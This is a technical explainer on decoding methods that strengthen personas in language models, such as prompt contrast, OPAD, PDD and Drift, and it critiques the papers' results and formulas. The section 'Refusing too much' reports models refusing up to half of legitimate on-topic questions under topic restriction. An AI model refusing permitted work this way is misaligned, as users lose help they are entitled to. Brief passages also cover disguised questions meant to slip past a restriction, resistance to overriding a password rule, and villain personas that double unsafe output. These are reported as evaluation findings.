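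Sanchez and colleagues then applied the method described above, using a chat model's default system prompt for the second pass. They edited GPT4All-J's system prompt to ask for a sad reply, for example, and had people compare replies with and without guidance. People preferred the guided reply most often at α = 2, where it received 75% of the votes for following the system prompt better. Guided replies did not become less relevant to the user's question until α reached 3.

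Another way to combine two prompts is to switch between them. *Persona Switch* (2026) compares the outputs of a plain prompt and a role-play prompt at each step and keeps one based on the logit gap. It tests this on reasoning questions with a fixed right answer. The method depends on the essential information staying the same whatever the persona, which isn't true when the persona is a child who should not know the melting point of iron.

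### Weak students and young writers

Dong and colleagues tested prompt contrast on five tasks with five open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The effects were largest on mathematics problems, which the models had to answer as a weak or a strong student. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved in each role.

| Model | Weak, α = 0 | Weak, α = 1 | Weak, α = 2 | Strong, α = 0 | Strong, α = 1 | Strong, α = 2 |
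|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

With contrast, the Qwen models finally followed the instruction to be weak at mathematics, and Qwen-2.5-14B dropped from 91% to 11%.

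The strong student is a useful control, because amplifying "you are good at mathematics" should not make a model worse at mathematics. At α = 2 it made every model worse, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.5% to 65.5%. Some of the weak student's errors at that strength are therefore probably due to general damage to the model rather than the persona. At α = 1 the strong student's score barely changed for four of the five models, while the weak student's score on the Qwen models fell by 42 to 60 points, so most of that drop comes from the persona. Raising α from 1 to 2 had no benefit on Llama, because the weak student stayed at 12.5% and the strong student lost another 10 points.

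Lower accuracy earns a better score on this task, all the way down to zero, so these scores don't show whether the errors are ones a weak student would make.

The reading-level task does have a target to hit. The models wrote essays as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, and one of the measures was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school year needed to read a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

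At α = 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's average distance from the target grade fell from 3.4 to 1.8, but the improvement varied widely by age. For a twelve-year-old middle-school student, the model's writing dropped from grade 12.9 to 6.9, almost exactly the target of 7. For a six-year-old, it dropped only from 8.2 to 6.6, with a target of 2, so the two personas wrote at nearly the same level. With a detailed prompt for an eighteen-year-old, the text dropped from grade 14.4, which was too hard, to 9.1, which was too easy for the target of 12. One value of α evidently doesn't suit every persona, even on the same model and task.

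The formula also can't detect whether a writer knows too much. "It's 1,538 degrees Celsius" is short, so it would not score as especially difficult. Dong and colleagues use the melting-point question to illustrate what contrast can correct, but none of their five tasks measures how often a child persona states facts she shouldn't know.

### Following instructions that suit an assistant

Contrast helped less with rules such as "use no commas" and "write at least 300 words", which don't conflict with the assistant default. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow such rules, a contrast strength (α) of 1 raised strict accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points on four models and by 8.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The average gain is about 3 points, although the paper reports 5.2. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no contrast.

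Contrast also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Dong and colleagues tested five versions of the same rules on Qwen-2.5-7B. Strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without contrast and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1, so even the worst version with contrast beat the best one without. The version that scored lowest without contrast ended up highest. Gains ranged from 1.2 to 11.6 points, and an operator who has already found a good wording should expect a gain near the bottom of that range.

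On the Prompt-Steering benchmark, contrast at a strength of 2 raised the summed index for one statement on all five models, for example from 0.76 to 0.87 on Llama-3.1-8B. On every model, one statement with contrast still scored below five statements without it, although the paper suggests that contrast makes one statement as effective as several. Five statements with contrast scored highest, between 0.91 and 0.97.

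Dong and colleagues write that models with lower initial accuracy on IFEval gained the most, but Qwen-2.5-7B started lowest and gained almost the least. Training seems to matter more than the starting score. Mu and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance with a plausibility threshold of 0.1 to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before and after fine-tuning it to obey system prompts. At α = 0.5 the scores changed as follows:

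| Test | Original model, no contrast | Original model, contrast | Fine-tuned model, no contrast | Fine-tuned model, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring distracting demonstrations | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Format rules in the system prompt | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Resisting attempts to override a password rule | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |

The gains on the fine-tuned model are small enough to be due to chance. Guidance seems to strengthen the system prompt's existing influence, which was too weak in the original model. Newer models that follow system prompts well may therefore gain little from guidance on ordinary instructions. These tests do not cover personas that go against a model's training.

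### Refusing too much

Dong and colleagues tested restricting models to one subject across 21 fields, and disguised some of the off-topic questions to get past the restriction. When the second prompt was the default one, acceptance of on-topic questions fell on all five models as α grew, although the paper says it "remains stable or even increases". Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate dropped from 98.9% to 72.5% at α = 1 and 43.9% at α = 2. At α = 2 it therefore refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer, which is too many for a practical assistant, however well it stays on topic.

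Replacing the default prompt with one that describes the fault repairs most of this damage. The researchers used prompts such as "You are an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role". The percentages for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Second prompt | α | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
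| None | 0 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Default assistant | 1 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| Default assistant | 2 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Overly helpful assistant | 1 | 98.2 | 44.1 | 3.1 |
| Overly helpful assistant | 2 | 97.1 | 55.3 | 3.5 |
| Overly helpful assistant | 3 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |

The best comparison is between settings where the model refuses about the same share of ordinary off-topic questions. With the default prompt at α = 1, it refuses 60.6% of them and accepts 72.5% of legitimate questions. With the explicit prompt at α = 3, it refuses slightly more off-topic questions and accepts 96.2% of legitimate ones.

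The explicit prompt does not help with disguised questions, even though the paper singles them out as its strength. At α = 2, all five models refused fewer of these questions with the explicit prompt than with the default prompt, and Qwen-2.5-14B also refused fewer than it did with ordinary prompting. The explicit prompt did not always make models stricter either, since Qwen-2.5-7B, which had been refusing almost half of its legitimate questions, became more willing to answer everything.

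The over-refusal probably occurs because restricting a model to one field makes refusals somewhat more probable on every question, including legitimate ones. Refusals are extremely rare under the default prompt, so this increase makes the ratio between the two probabilities very large, and contrast promotes refusals as it promoted "teddy". Dong and colleagues describe no plausibility threshold, which might have removed the least likely refusals.

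### Contrasting with a description of the reader

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula to adapt replies to the user. The first input contained a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler", and the second left it out. With the toddler example, Llama-2-7B-chat explained Newton's second law with a formal definition when the contrast strength, λ, was negative, and with "WOWZA!", giggles and a chase after a toy when λ was 3.

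Fifteen people each rated how well 70 film descriptions suited someone who liked a certain genre, without knowing the contrast strength, λ, used for each description. The ratings rose with λ (rank correlation 0.67). In a wider comparison judged by GPT-4, contrast changed the degree of personalisation more reliably than including one example reply or repeatedly asking for something more personal. Including the example sometimes made personalisation worse.

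Contrast changed the content of the replies as well as their style. When a fan of comedies asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, the model described it as a science-fiction film at λ = −1. At the highest setting, it looked for jokes and described one actor's delivery as campy. A strong persona setting can therefore distort a reply's claims about the world. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell only slightly, by at most 4.6% at λ = 3, but those questions were multiple-choice, which leaves less room for invention than an open description.

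Negative values of α worked less well than expected from the formula. Subtracting "I am of low STEM proficiency" had a weaker effect than adding "I am of high STEM proficiency". To reduce a trait, it is therefore better to describe its opposite and use a positive α.

He and colleagues also found a problem with using an empty second prompt. The sentence about low proficiency indicates the user's level but also mentions science, so amplifying it makes scientific words in general more likely. Contrasting it with a sentence about high proficiency cancels the shared topic and leaves the difference in level. The weak-student persona could have the same problem when contrasted with a default assistant, because its prompt adds schoolwork as well as weakness. Contrasting it with a strong-student prompt would leave only the weakness.

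### Bringing out a villain's values

Ordinary prompting already conveys many details of a full character profile well, so Jun and colleagues looked for the parts that models leave out. In their test of longer scenes, immoral personality traits lowered the scores only slightly, while immoral goals and moral beliefs lowered them the most.

They also found evidence that training contributes to the problem. They compared OLMo-3.1-32B before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. After this training, scores for fidelity to the profile rose from 15.9 to 16.7 in scenes with mostly moral characters, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in scenes with mostly immoral ones. The immoral characters had scored lower overall even before this training, so it isn't the only cause.

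The proposed remedy, field-aware contrastive decoding, keeps the full profile in the first prompt. For the second prompt, a classifier marks each field of the profile as moral or immoral, and the software deletes the immoral ones, except for personal details such as name and age. If too little remains, the software adds fields that models portray well anyway. The villain in the second prompt has the same name, history and manner of speaking, but not his worst intentions. Contrasting the two prompts then amplifies mainly what the deleted fields contribute.

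With α = 1, fidelity in scenes with mostly immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 on Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. In scenes with mostly moral characters, it rose from 11.4 to 13.9 on Qwen3-8B and fell slightly on Mistral-Small, from 27.1 to 26.2. Measures of story quality and of how human the characters seemed changed much less.

Jun and colleagues also tried other ways to build the second prompt. The table gives the overall scene scores on Qwen3-8B.

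| Second prompt | Mostly moral characters | Mostly immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompting) | 24.9 | 18.9 |
| Personal details only | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| Profile without random fields | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| Profile without any value-laden fields | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Profile without immoral fields | 27.1 | 22.6 |

Cutting the second profile down to only personal details gave worse scores than using no contrast. The two prompts then differed in almost the whole character, so the contrast amplified nearly everything at once. Contrasting a long profile with "You are a helpful assistant" may have the same problem, but this experiment did not test that.

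Amplifying a villain's values can make the output less safe. A separate safety model flagged 0.30% of the lines in Qwen3-8B's mostly immoral scenes as unsafe under ordinary decoding and 0.69% with contrast. On Mistral-Small, the share rose from 0.22% to 0.50%. Both shares stayed low but more than doubled, and the test scenes had no user trying to get harmful content out of the character.

Deleting fields is a fairly coarse way to choose what to amplify, because a single α still applies to everything that differs between the two prompts. He et al. name this as the main limitation of their method. The natural extension is to give each attribute its own weight.

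### Choosing the second prompt, α and the threshold

The second prompt should match the persona prompt in everything except what the operator wants to strengthen. For a one-line persona, the model's default system prompt is a reasonable start. If the replies change in unwanted ways, the operator can write a second prompt that describes the specific fault. For the six-year-old, that could be "You are a six-year-old child who knows as much as an encyclopaedia". Both prompts then describe a child but differ in how much she knows. For a long profile, a better second prompt is a copy of the profile without the fields that fail to show in the replies.

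Sanchez and colleagues suggest checking any pair of prompts by listing the tokens whose logits differ most between them at each step. For a prompt about a dragon flying over Paris, the tokens whose logits rose most included "dragon" and "cathedral", and those whose logits fell included "1913" and "Queensland". If the list for the child persona is mostly names of toys and contains no expressions of doubt, the contrast is amplifying the wrong part of the prompt.

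Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1 and going up to 2 for personas that strongly oppose the assistant default. Less may be enough for ordinary instructions, since α = 0.2 gave most of the gain on format rules in Mu and colleagues' tests on the original Llama model. Tests by He and colleagues ran into numerical problems from about α = 4 upwards. Sanchez and Mu both write γ for 1 + α, so their γ = 1.5 corresponds to α = 0.5.

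A sensible way to set α is to raise it in steps of 0.25 or 0.5 and score two sets of questions at each step. One set tests the persona, and the other is a control that tests something the persona should not change, such as legitimate questions for a specialist or mathematics for a strong student. The operator should stop when the persona score levels off or the control score starts to fall. With greedy decoding, she should also read some of the replies at each step, because an average can hide a sudden failure on a few questions.

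Simulating a population also requires checking that the replies still vary enough, because a hundred simulated pupils who all begin with "Um" would be a bad sample of a class even if each were convincing. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of how spread out it is) from 5.4 to 4.7. On programming problems, stronger guidance also lowered the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed, because some rare solutions disappeared. A study by He and colleagues found little change in the diversity of open-ended text, so the effect may depend on the model and the task.

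The usual starting value for the plausibility threshold β is 0.1. Mu and colleagues found that the threshold brought only modest gains, but they tested low values of α, and the risk of selecting near-impossible tokens grows with α. Setting the threshold too high defeats the purpose of the method. At β = 1, only the persona prompt's most probable token remains, so α has no effect.

Even a moderate threshold limits what contrast can do. If "Um" had a probability of only 5% under the persona prompt and "Iron" had 66%, a β of 0.1 would remove "Um", and no value of α could restore it. Lowering the threshold would keep "Um" but also many worse candidates. A better fix is to add a line to the persona prompt saying that the child often hesitates.

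## Weighting each persona attribute during decoding

Prompt-contrast decoding amplifies everything that differs between two prompts by the same amount. Persona Dynamic Decoding (PDD), which Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, instead gives each attribute of a character profile its own weight and recalculates the weights for every reply. It draws on psychological research suggesting that different situations bring out different parts of a personality. In the paper's example, a character named Guo Furong's personality traits and special skills matter most when she banters about martial arts, while her views on life and education matter more when she gives a friend guidance.

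PDD produces a reply in five steps.

1. The model drafts a reply from the full prompt, which contains the scene, the profile and the latest message.
2. The software removes one attribute from the profile at a time and measures how much less probable the draft becomes. The result is the attribute's persona importance.
3. It keeps the two attributes with the highest importance.
4. The model then starts the reply again. For each new token, it runs once with the full profile and once without each of the two attributes, and the differences give every candidate token two rewards.
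5. The software combines the rewards, using the importances as weights, adjusts the token probabilities and picks a token.

The draft only sets the weights, and none of its text carries over into the final reply. Steps 4 and 5 extend an earlier method that steers towards a single instruction.

### Rewarding a single instruction

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, introduced this earlier method, OPAD. It runs the model with and without an instruction, such as "act as a poet", and rewards each candidate token $v$ for being more probable with it:

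$$r(v) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{with}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{without}}(v)}, \qquad p(v) \propto \pi_{\text{with}}(v)\,\exp\!\big(r(v)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi$ denotes the model's own probabilities and $p$ the steered ones. The number β controls how far the steered probabilities may move from the model's own, and is unrelated to the plausibility threshold also called β in prompt-contrast decoding. Substituting the reward into the second formula gives $\pi_{\text{with}}\,(\pi_{\text{with}}/\pi_{\text{without}})^{1/\beta}$, which is prompt contrast with strength α = 1/β, so a smaller β means stronger steering.

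Zhu and colleagues tested OPAD on four personas: a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. A judge model compared each steered reply with an unsteered reply generated from the same persona prompt, and could call a tie.

| Model | Steered reply better | Steered reply worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 30.3% | 22.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 56.0% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.5% | 15.3% |
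| Vicuna-33B | 39.5% | 12.5% |

The researchers conclude that OPAD helps most when a model knows enough to portray the persona but follows the instruction imperfectly. The smallest model lacks the knowledge, and the largest already follows the prompt fairly well. But Pythia belongs to a different model family, so its size may not be the only reason for its low score.

Stronger steering, which here means a lower β, did not give better results. At β = 2, which corresponds to α = 0.5, the steered replies won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3%. At β = 1 they won slightly more, 57%, but lost 18.8%. At β = 0.5 they won only 39% and lost 48.8%. Zhu and colleagues also warn that strict adherence to an instruction can make replies formulaic.

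OPAD's full reward has a second term, the same log ratio for the previous token. According to the formula, this term should have no effect. The previous token is already fixed, so the term adds the same amount to every candidate's reward, and that amount cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Yet on Mistral-7B, adding the term raised the share of wins over the plain prompt from 30.3% to 38.3%, with losses almost unchanged. The code may differ from the formula, for example by adding the previous step's log ratios for the whole vocabulary. Otherwise, the improvement must come from noise in the evaluation.

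The theoretical case for the reward is also weaker than it looks. Zhu and colleagues want the steered distribution to be close to the replies people would prefer, but they have no such replies at decoding time, so they push the distribution away from the uninstructed model's. They argue that this serves the same goal if the uninstructed model is poor and the instruction is good. But a distribution can be far from a bad one without being close to the preferred one. Suppose the ideal child says "Um" 80% of the time and "Iron" 20%, while the uninstructed model says "Iron" 89%, "Um" 10% and "teddy" 1%. By the standard measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the ideal child is 1.4 away from the uninstructed model. A child who always says "teddy" is 4.6 away, so maximising the distance alone would favour that child over the ideal one. OPAD depends on the penalty in the next formula to prevent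 this.

### Deriving the exponential formula

The KL divergence of a distribution $p$ from the model's own distribution $\pi$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. OPAD and PDD both look for the distribution that earns the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the model:

$$\max_p\; \sum_v p(v)R(v) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

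The probabilities must sum to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier φ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(v)$ to zero gives

$$R(v) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{p(v)}{\pi(v)} + 1\Big) - \varphi = 0$$

Solving for $p(v)$ gives $\pi(v)\exp(R(v)/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every token. That factor only has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$p^*(v) = \frac{\pi(v)\exp(R(v)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_u \pi(u)\exp(R(u)/\beta)$$

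To confirm that this is the maximum, we can rearrange the solution to express $R(v)$ in terms of $p^*(v)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p=p^*$.

For example, suppose the model gives "Iron" a probability of 80% and "Um" 20%, with rewards of −1 and +1. At β = 2 the probability of "Um" rises to 40%, at β = 1 to 65% and at β = 0.5 to 93%.

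The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that physicists know the solution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The formula also describes the ideal result of fine-tuning a model with human feedback, where $R$ is a trained model of people's preferences. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same interpretation to rewards that come from checking whether an answer is correct.

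In fine-tuning, however, the formula applies to whole replies, so computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible reply, which is impossible in practice. OPAD and PDD apply the formula to one token at a time, so the sum covers only the vocabulary. This makes the calculation easy but ignores the rewards that later tokens earn. Suppose "Um" and "Well" are equally probable and neither earns a reward, but "Um" always leads to a token with a reward of 1 and "Well" to one with a reward of −1. With β = 1, the best distribution over whole replies starts with "Um" 88% of the time, while the token-by-token version starts with it only half the time.

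### Measuring importance with a draft

To calculate the importance of attribute $i$, PDD compares the probability of the draft $G$ under the full prompt $T$ with its probability under $T_i$, the same prompt without that attribute:

$$I_i = \log\frac{P(G\mid T)}{P(G\mid T_i)}$$

The model doesn't write anything new for this comparison and only processes the existing draft under each prompt.

Suppose the six-year-old's profile has four attributes. A user asks for the melting point of iron, and the draft is "Um, really really hot?" The probabilities in this example are invented.

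| Profile | Probability of the draft | Importance of the missing attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.020 | |
| Without "is six years old" | 0.001 | 3.00 |
| Without "has never had a science lesson" | 0.005 | 1.39 |
| Without "loves dinosaurs" | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Without "has a brother called Tom" | 0.021 | −0.05 |

PDD would keep the child's age and her lack of science lessons. If the next question were about her favourite animal, the dinosaurs would probably rank higher.

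Removing attributes one at a time can underestimate the importance of those that overlap. If the profile also included "is in the first year of school", the model could still infer the child's age after losing "is six years old". Each attribute would then score low, even if removing both would change the draft completely. To avoid this, an operator can merge attributes that imply each other before running PDD.

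Importance also grows with the length of the draft. If an attribute makes every token 10% more probable, its importance is about 1 for a draft of ten tokens and 9.5 for a draft of a hundred. The attributes may still rank in the same order within a draft, but their importances also set the strength of the steering. Because the paper's formulas contain no correction for length, a long draft could cause much stronger steering than a short one at the same β.

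Liu and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the reply. Calculating this exactly would require every possible reply, so they use a single draft. The average log ratio over many sampled drafts would estimate the KL divergence between the model's replies with and without the attribute. A single draft gives a much noisier estimate, and two equally good drafts can rank the attributes differently.

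Human experts and three judge models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and GPT-5) rated the resulting rankings on five criteria, including relevance to the scene and overlap between the top attributes. Liu and colleagues report consistently good ratings for both base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The ratings show that the rankings look sensible to a reader, but it would take a comparison with randomly chosen attributes to show that amplifying the top two improves a reply more than amplifying two others.

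### Combining the rewards

For each of the attributes it keeps, PDD computes a reward $r_i$ in the same way as OPAD, as the log ratio between a token's probabilities with the full profile and without the attribute. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum, $R=\sum_i I_i r_i$. Leaving aside the term for the previous token, the exponential formula then becomes

$$p(v)\propto \pi(v\mid T)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi(v\mid T)}{\pi(v\mid T_i)}\right)^{I_i/\beta}$$

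This is prompt contrast with a separate strength of $I_i/\beta$ for each attribute. The second prompt in each comparison contains the rest of the profile, so the comparison isolates one attribute.

Liu and colleagues worry that a plain sum could push all the rewards up together and blur their order of priority. They therefore divide it by the length of the reward vector:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_i I_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

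By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the length of the importance vector, and equals it only when the rewards have the same proportions as the importances. With importances of 2 and 1, the maximum is √5, or about 2.24. The table shows the result for five candidate tokens.

| Rewards of the token | Weighted sum | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2.24 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 2.00 |
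| (0, 3) | 3 | 1.00 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 0.05 | 2.24 |
| (−0.02, −0.01) | −0.05 | −2.24 |

The division removes the size of the effect. A token that the two attributes make about 2% and 1% more probable gets the same normalised reward as one that they make 7.4 and 2.7 times as probable. The first token also scores higher than one with a large reward for the more important attribute and none for the other.

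The last two rows differ by 4.47 after normalisation, so at β = 1 the formula multiplies the odds between those tokens by $e^{4.47}$, or about 87. With the plain sum, the odds would change by only about 10%. If the model originally gave the first token a probability of 5% and the second 95%, the normalised adjustment would raise the first to 82%, although the persona had almost no bearing on either. Such tiny differences before normalisation should be common, because removing one attribute from a long profile hardly affects most words.

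This calculation assumes that each candidate token has its own reward, which the paper doesn't state clearly. The paper defines the reward as a function of the prompt and the text so far. If the reward depended on nothing else, all candidates would have the same reward, $\exp(R/\beta)$ would cancel and PDD would have no effect. But the formula for $Z$ adds up the rewards over candidate tokens, so the rewards must differ between them. A separate reward for each token is the most natural reading of the formulas. The paper links to no code that could confirm this, so the software may work differently.

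PDD also inherits OPAD's term for the previous token, which does matter here. If the previous token had rewards of (2, 1), the last two rows of the table become (2.02, 1.01) and (1.98, 0.99). Both then have a normalised reward of 2.24, so the formula no longer favours either. Steering would therefore nearly vanish after a token that strongly expresses the persona and return at full strength after a neutral one. This seems to be an accidental result of combining the two formulas, since nothing in the paper's argument requires it.

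The replies printed in the paper are fluent, which would be surprising if trivial differences often changed the odds 87-fold. Perhaps the importances are usually much smaller than 2. With importances of 0.2 and 0.1, the odds between the same two tokens would change only 1.6-fold. The term for the previous token may also suppress many of the changes, or the software may limit them in a way the paper doesn't describe.

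The ceiling on PDD's normalised reward prevents a nearly impossible word such as "teddy" from getting an enormous reward, as it can in ordinary prompt contrast. Adding a constant to the denominator would keep this ceiling and reduce the problem with tiny differences. A constant of 0.5, for instance, gives a reward of 1.83 for (2, 1) but only 0.10 for (0.02, 0.01). For anyone implementing PDD from the paper, both this version and the plain sum are worth comparing with the published formula.

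### Learning the weights from a user's choices

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weighted decoding to match individual users' preferences. Each attribute is a single word, such as "concise", "emotional" or "technical". It compares the prompt "You are an AI assistant" with a version that includes the word, so no attribute needs training.

The weights come from 50 to 100 pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other. For each pair and attribute, the software calculates how much the attribute's prompt raises the log probability of each reply, then subtracts the rejected reply's figure from the preferred reply's. It adds up these differences across all pairs, and the totals for the attributes form a vector $d$. The best weight vector of length 1 points in the same direction, $w = d/\lVert d\rVert$. If the totals are 3 for "concise" and −4 for "old-fashioned",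 the weights are 0.6 and −0.8, and the negative weight steers the model away from old-fashioned language.

With $z$ for the main model's logits, decoding then uses

$$z_{\text{steered}} = z + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,(z_i - z_{\text{base}})$$

where $z_i$ and $z_{\text{base}}$ are the logits with and without the attribute word. A small model can supply both, provided that it divides text into the same tokens as the main one. Kim and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama with the help of a 1-billion-parameter one.

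With 50 examples from one real user, Drift correctly predicted which of two replies that user would prefer about 70% of the time. In tests on simulated users, it did better with 50 examples than a reward model trained on 500, and after it learned from 100 examples, its replies beat the unsteered model's in 61% to 63% of comparisons. The six real users were not available to judge new text, so for them the researchers could test only the predictions and look at individual cases. One of the six had said they used language models only to learn languages, and Drift gave "concise" a high weight and "old-fashioned" and "proverb" negative weights.

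Drift normalises the weights, whereas PDD normalises the rewards. Dividing the importances (2, 1) by their vector length gives weights of 0.89 and 0.45. A token with rewards of (2, 1) still gets a weighted reward of 2.24, but one with (0.02, 0.01) gets only 0.02. At β = 1, the odds between this second token and its negative counterpart then change by less than 5%, whereas in PDD they change 87-fold. Fixing the length of the weight vector would also stop a longer draft from strengthening PDD's steering.

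Drift has a different weakness in role-play because it keeps a user's weights the same in every scene. It also made the model less certain of its next word, raising the average entropy from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend sampling only from the more probable tokens. The plausibility threshold from prompt-contrast decoding would also work for this.

### Testing the settings

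Liu and colleagues tested PDD's settings on CharacterEval, a set of 1,785 dialogues with 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts. CharacterEval's scoring model, CharacterRM, rates replies for qualities such as accurate knowledge and a fitting way of speaking.

Normalising the reward produced a small improvement:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, score | Qwen2.5-7B, wins | Llama-3-8B, score | Llama-3-8B, wins |
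|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 2.80 | 38% | 2.71 | 32% |
| Normalised | 2.85 | 42% | 2.81 | 40% |

These results show that the normalised version is usable, but they don't show that it helps by keeping the rewards in order of priority, because normalisation also limits the size of the reward. Long drafts can produce large importances, so the plain sum may have been too strong at β = 1. A fairer test would tune β separately for each version and include Drift's normalisation as a third option.

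As PDD amplified more attributes, scores rose and then fell, and the best number of attributes differed slightly between models. Liu and colleagues chose two, and blame the decline on irrelevant attributes and numerical instability. The normalisation could also explain it. With importances of 2 and 1, a token with rewards of (1, 0.5) has a normalised reward of 2.24. If a third attribute is added with an importance of 0 and a reward of 3 for this token, the numerator stays the same but the denominator grows, so the normalised reward falls to 0.78. An irrelevant attribute can thus weaken the steering even when its importance is zero.

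β had a larger effect. At β = 2, PDD's replies won 24.5% of comparisons, lost 16.5% and tied the rest. They won 40.5% at β = 1 and 43% at β = 0.25. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report worse results when β is very small. The share of wins did not fall, so the worse results must come from more losses and fewer ties, which an operator who counts only wins would miss.

With the normalised reward, lowering β quickly makes trivial differences decisive. With importances of 2 and 1, the reward can change the odds between two tokens up to 9-fold at β = 2, 87-fold at β = 1 and more than 7,000-fold at β = 0.5. The reported setting of β = 1 is therefore only a starting point, especially for replies longer than a line of dialogue.

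In one of the printed examples, Ron is surprised that Hermione is writing to Viktor Krum. With the plain profile, she tells him that she is writing a novel about a wizarding tournament. With the stronger persona produced by PDD, she praises Krum's notes on Transfiguration and tells Ron to get back to studying for their exams. The second reply is recognisably Hermione, whose profile lists Transfiguration among her academic strengths, but neither the profile nor the scene mentions any notes. Amplifying an attribute makes the model use it, sometimes by inventing a fact. A judge looking for signs of the character may reward such inventions.

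### When the draft misses the persona

The importance formula originally required a correct reply, one that a person had written or approved. Such replies are rarely available for role-play, so PDD uses the model's own draft instead. Liu and colleagues argue that this substitution works if the probabilities of the draft and the correct reply rise and fall together.

They support this with a lower bound on the chance that the draft ranks two attributes in the right order. Let $t$ be the factor by which the draft's probability changes when an attribute is missing. A value of 0.4 means that the draft becomes 60% less probable. An increasing function $h$ turns $t$ into the corresponding factor for the correct reply, with some random error. If the draft separates two attributes by a given amount, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random error can be large, gives

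$$P(\text{right order}) \ge 1 - \frac{4s^2}{\big(h(t_2)-h(t_1)\big)^2}$$

Here $s$ is the size of the error relative to the probability of the correct reply. The paper assumes that $s$ is 0.1, that $t_1$ is 0.4 for the more important attribute and that $t_2$ is about twice as high. The bound then depends on the shape of $h$:

| Assumed relation | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| $h(t)=\sqrt{t}$ | 0.431 |
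| $h(t)=t$ | 0.757 |
| $h(t)=t^2$ | 0.833 |

The paper swaps the words "convex" and "concave" for the first and last of these functions, but the numbers are correct. They are less reassuring than Liu and colleagues suggest. Tossing a coin would put two attributes in the right order half the time, so a guarantee of 43% is useless. The other two bounds depend heavily on the assumed error $s$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the middle bound from 0.757 to 0.03. The ranking may still be right when the bound is low, but this argument can't be used to show that it is.

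To support the assumption, the researchers took 200 examples with known correct replies and found a clear positive correlation between the probability of the model's reply and that of the correct one. But this correlation is across different questions, and it could arise just because some questions call for shorter replies, which have higher probabilities because there are fewer factors to multiply. PDD depends on the two probabilities changing together when an attribute is removed from a single prompt, which the experiment didn't test.

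The model's default assistant behavior can break that link. Suppose the draft reply for the six-year-old is "Iron melts at 1,538 degrees Celsius", with a probability of 0.30 under the full profile. The reply would be more natural without her age in the profile, so its probability might rise to 0.35. The importance of her age is then log(0.30/0.35), or −0.15. PDD would rank her age below attributes that made no difference, even though her age should have changed the answer. If the draft had been in character, such as "Um, really really hot?", her age would have ranked first.

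If the child's age still made the top two, because the profile was short or the other attributes scored even lower, the result would be worse. The negative importance would reverse the effect of the reward, so the method would penalise the words that her age makes more likely and weaken the persona.

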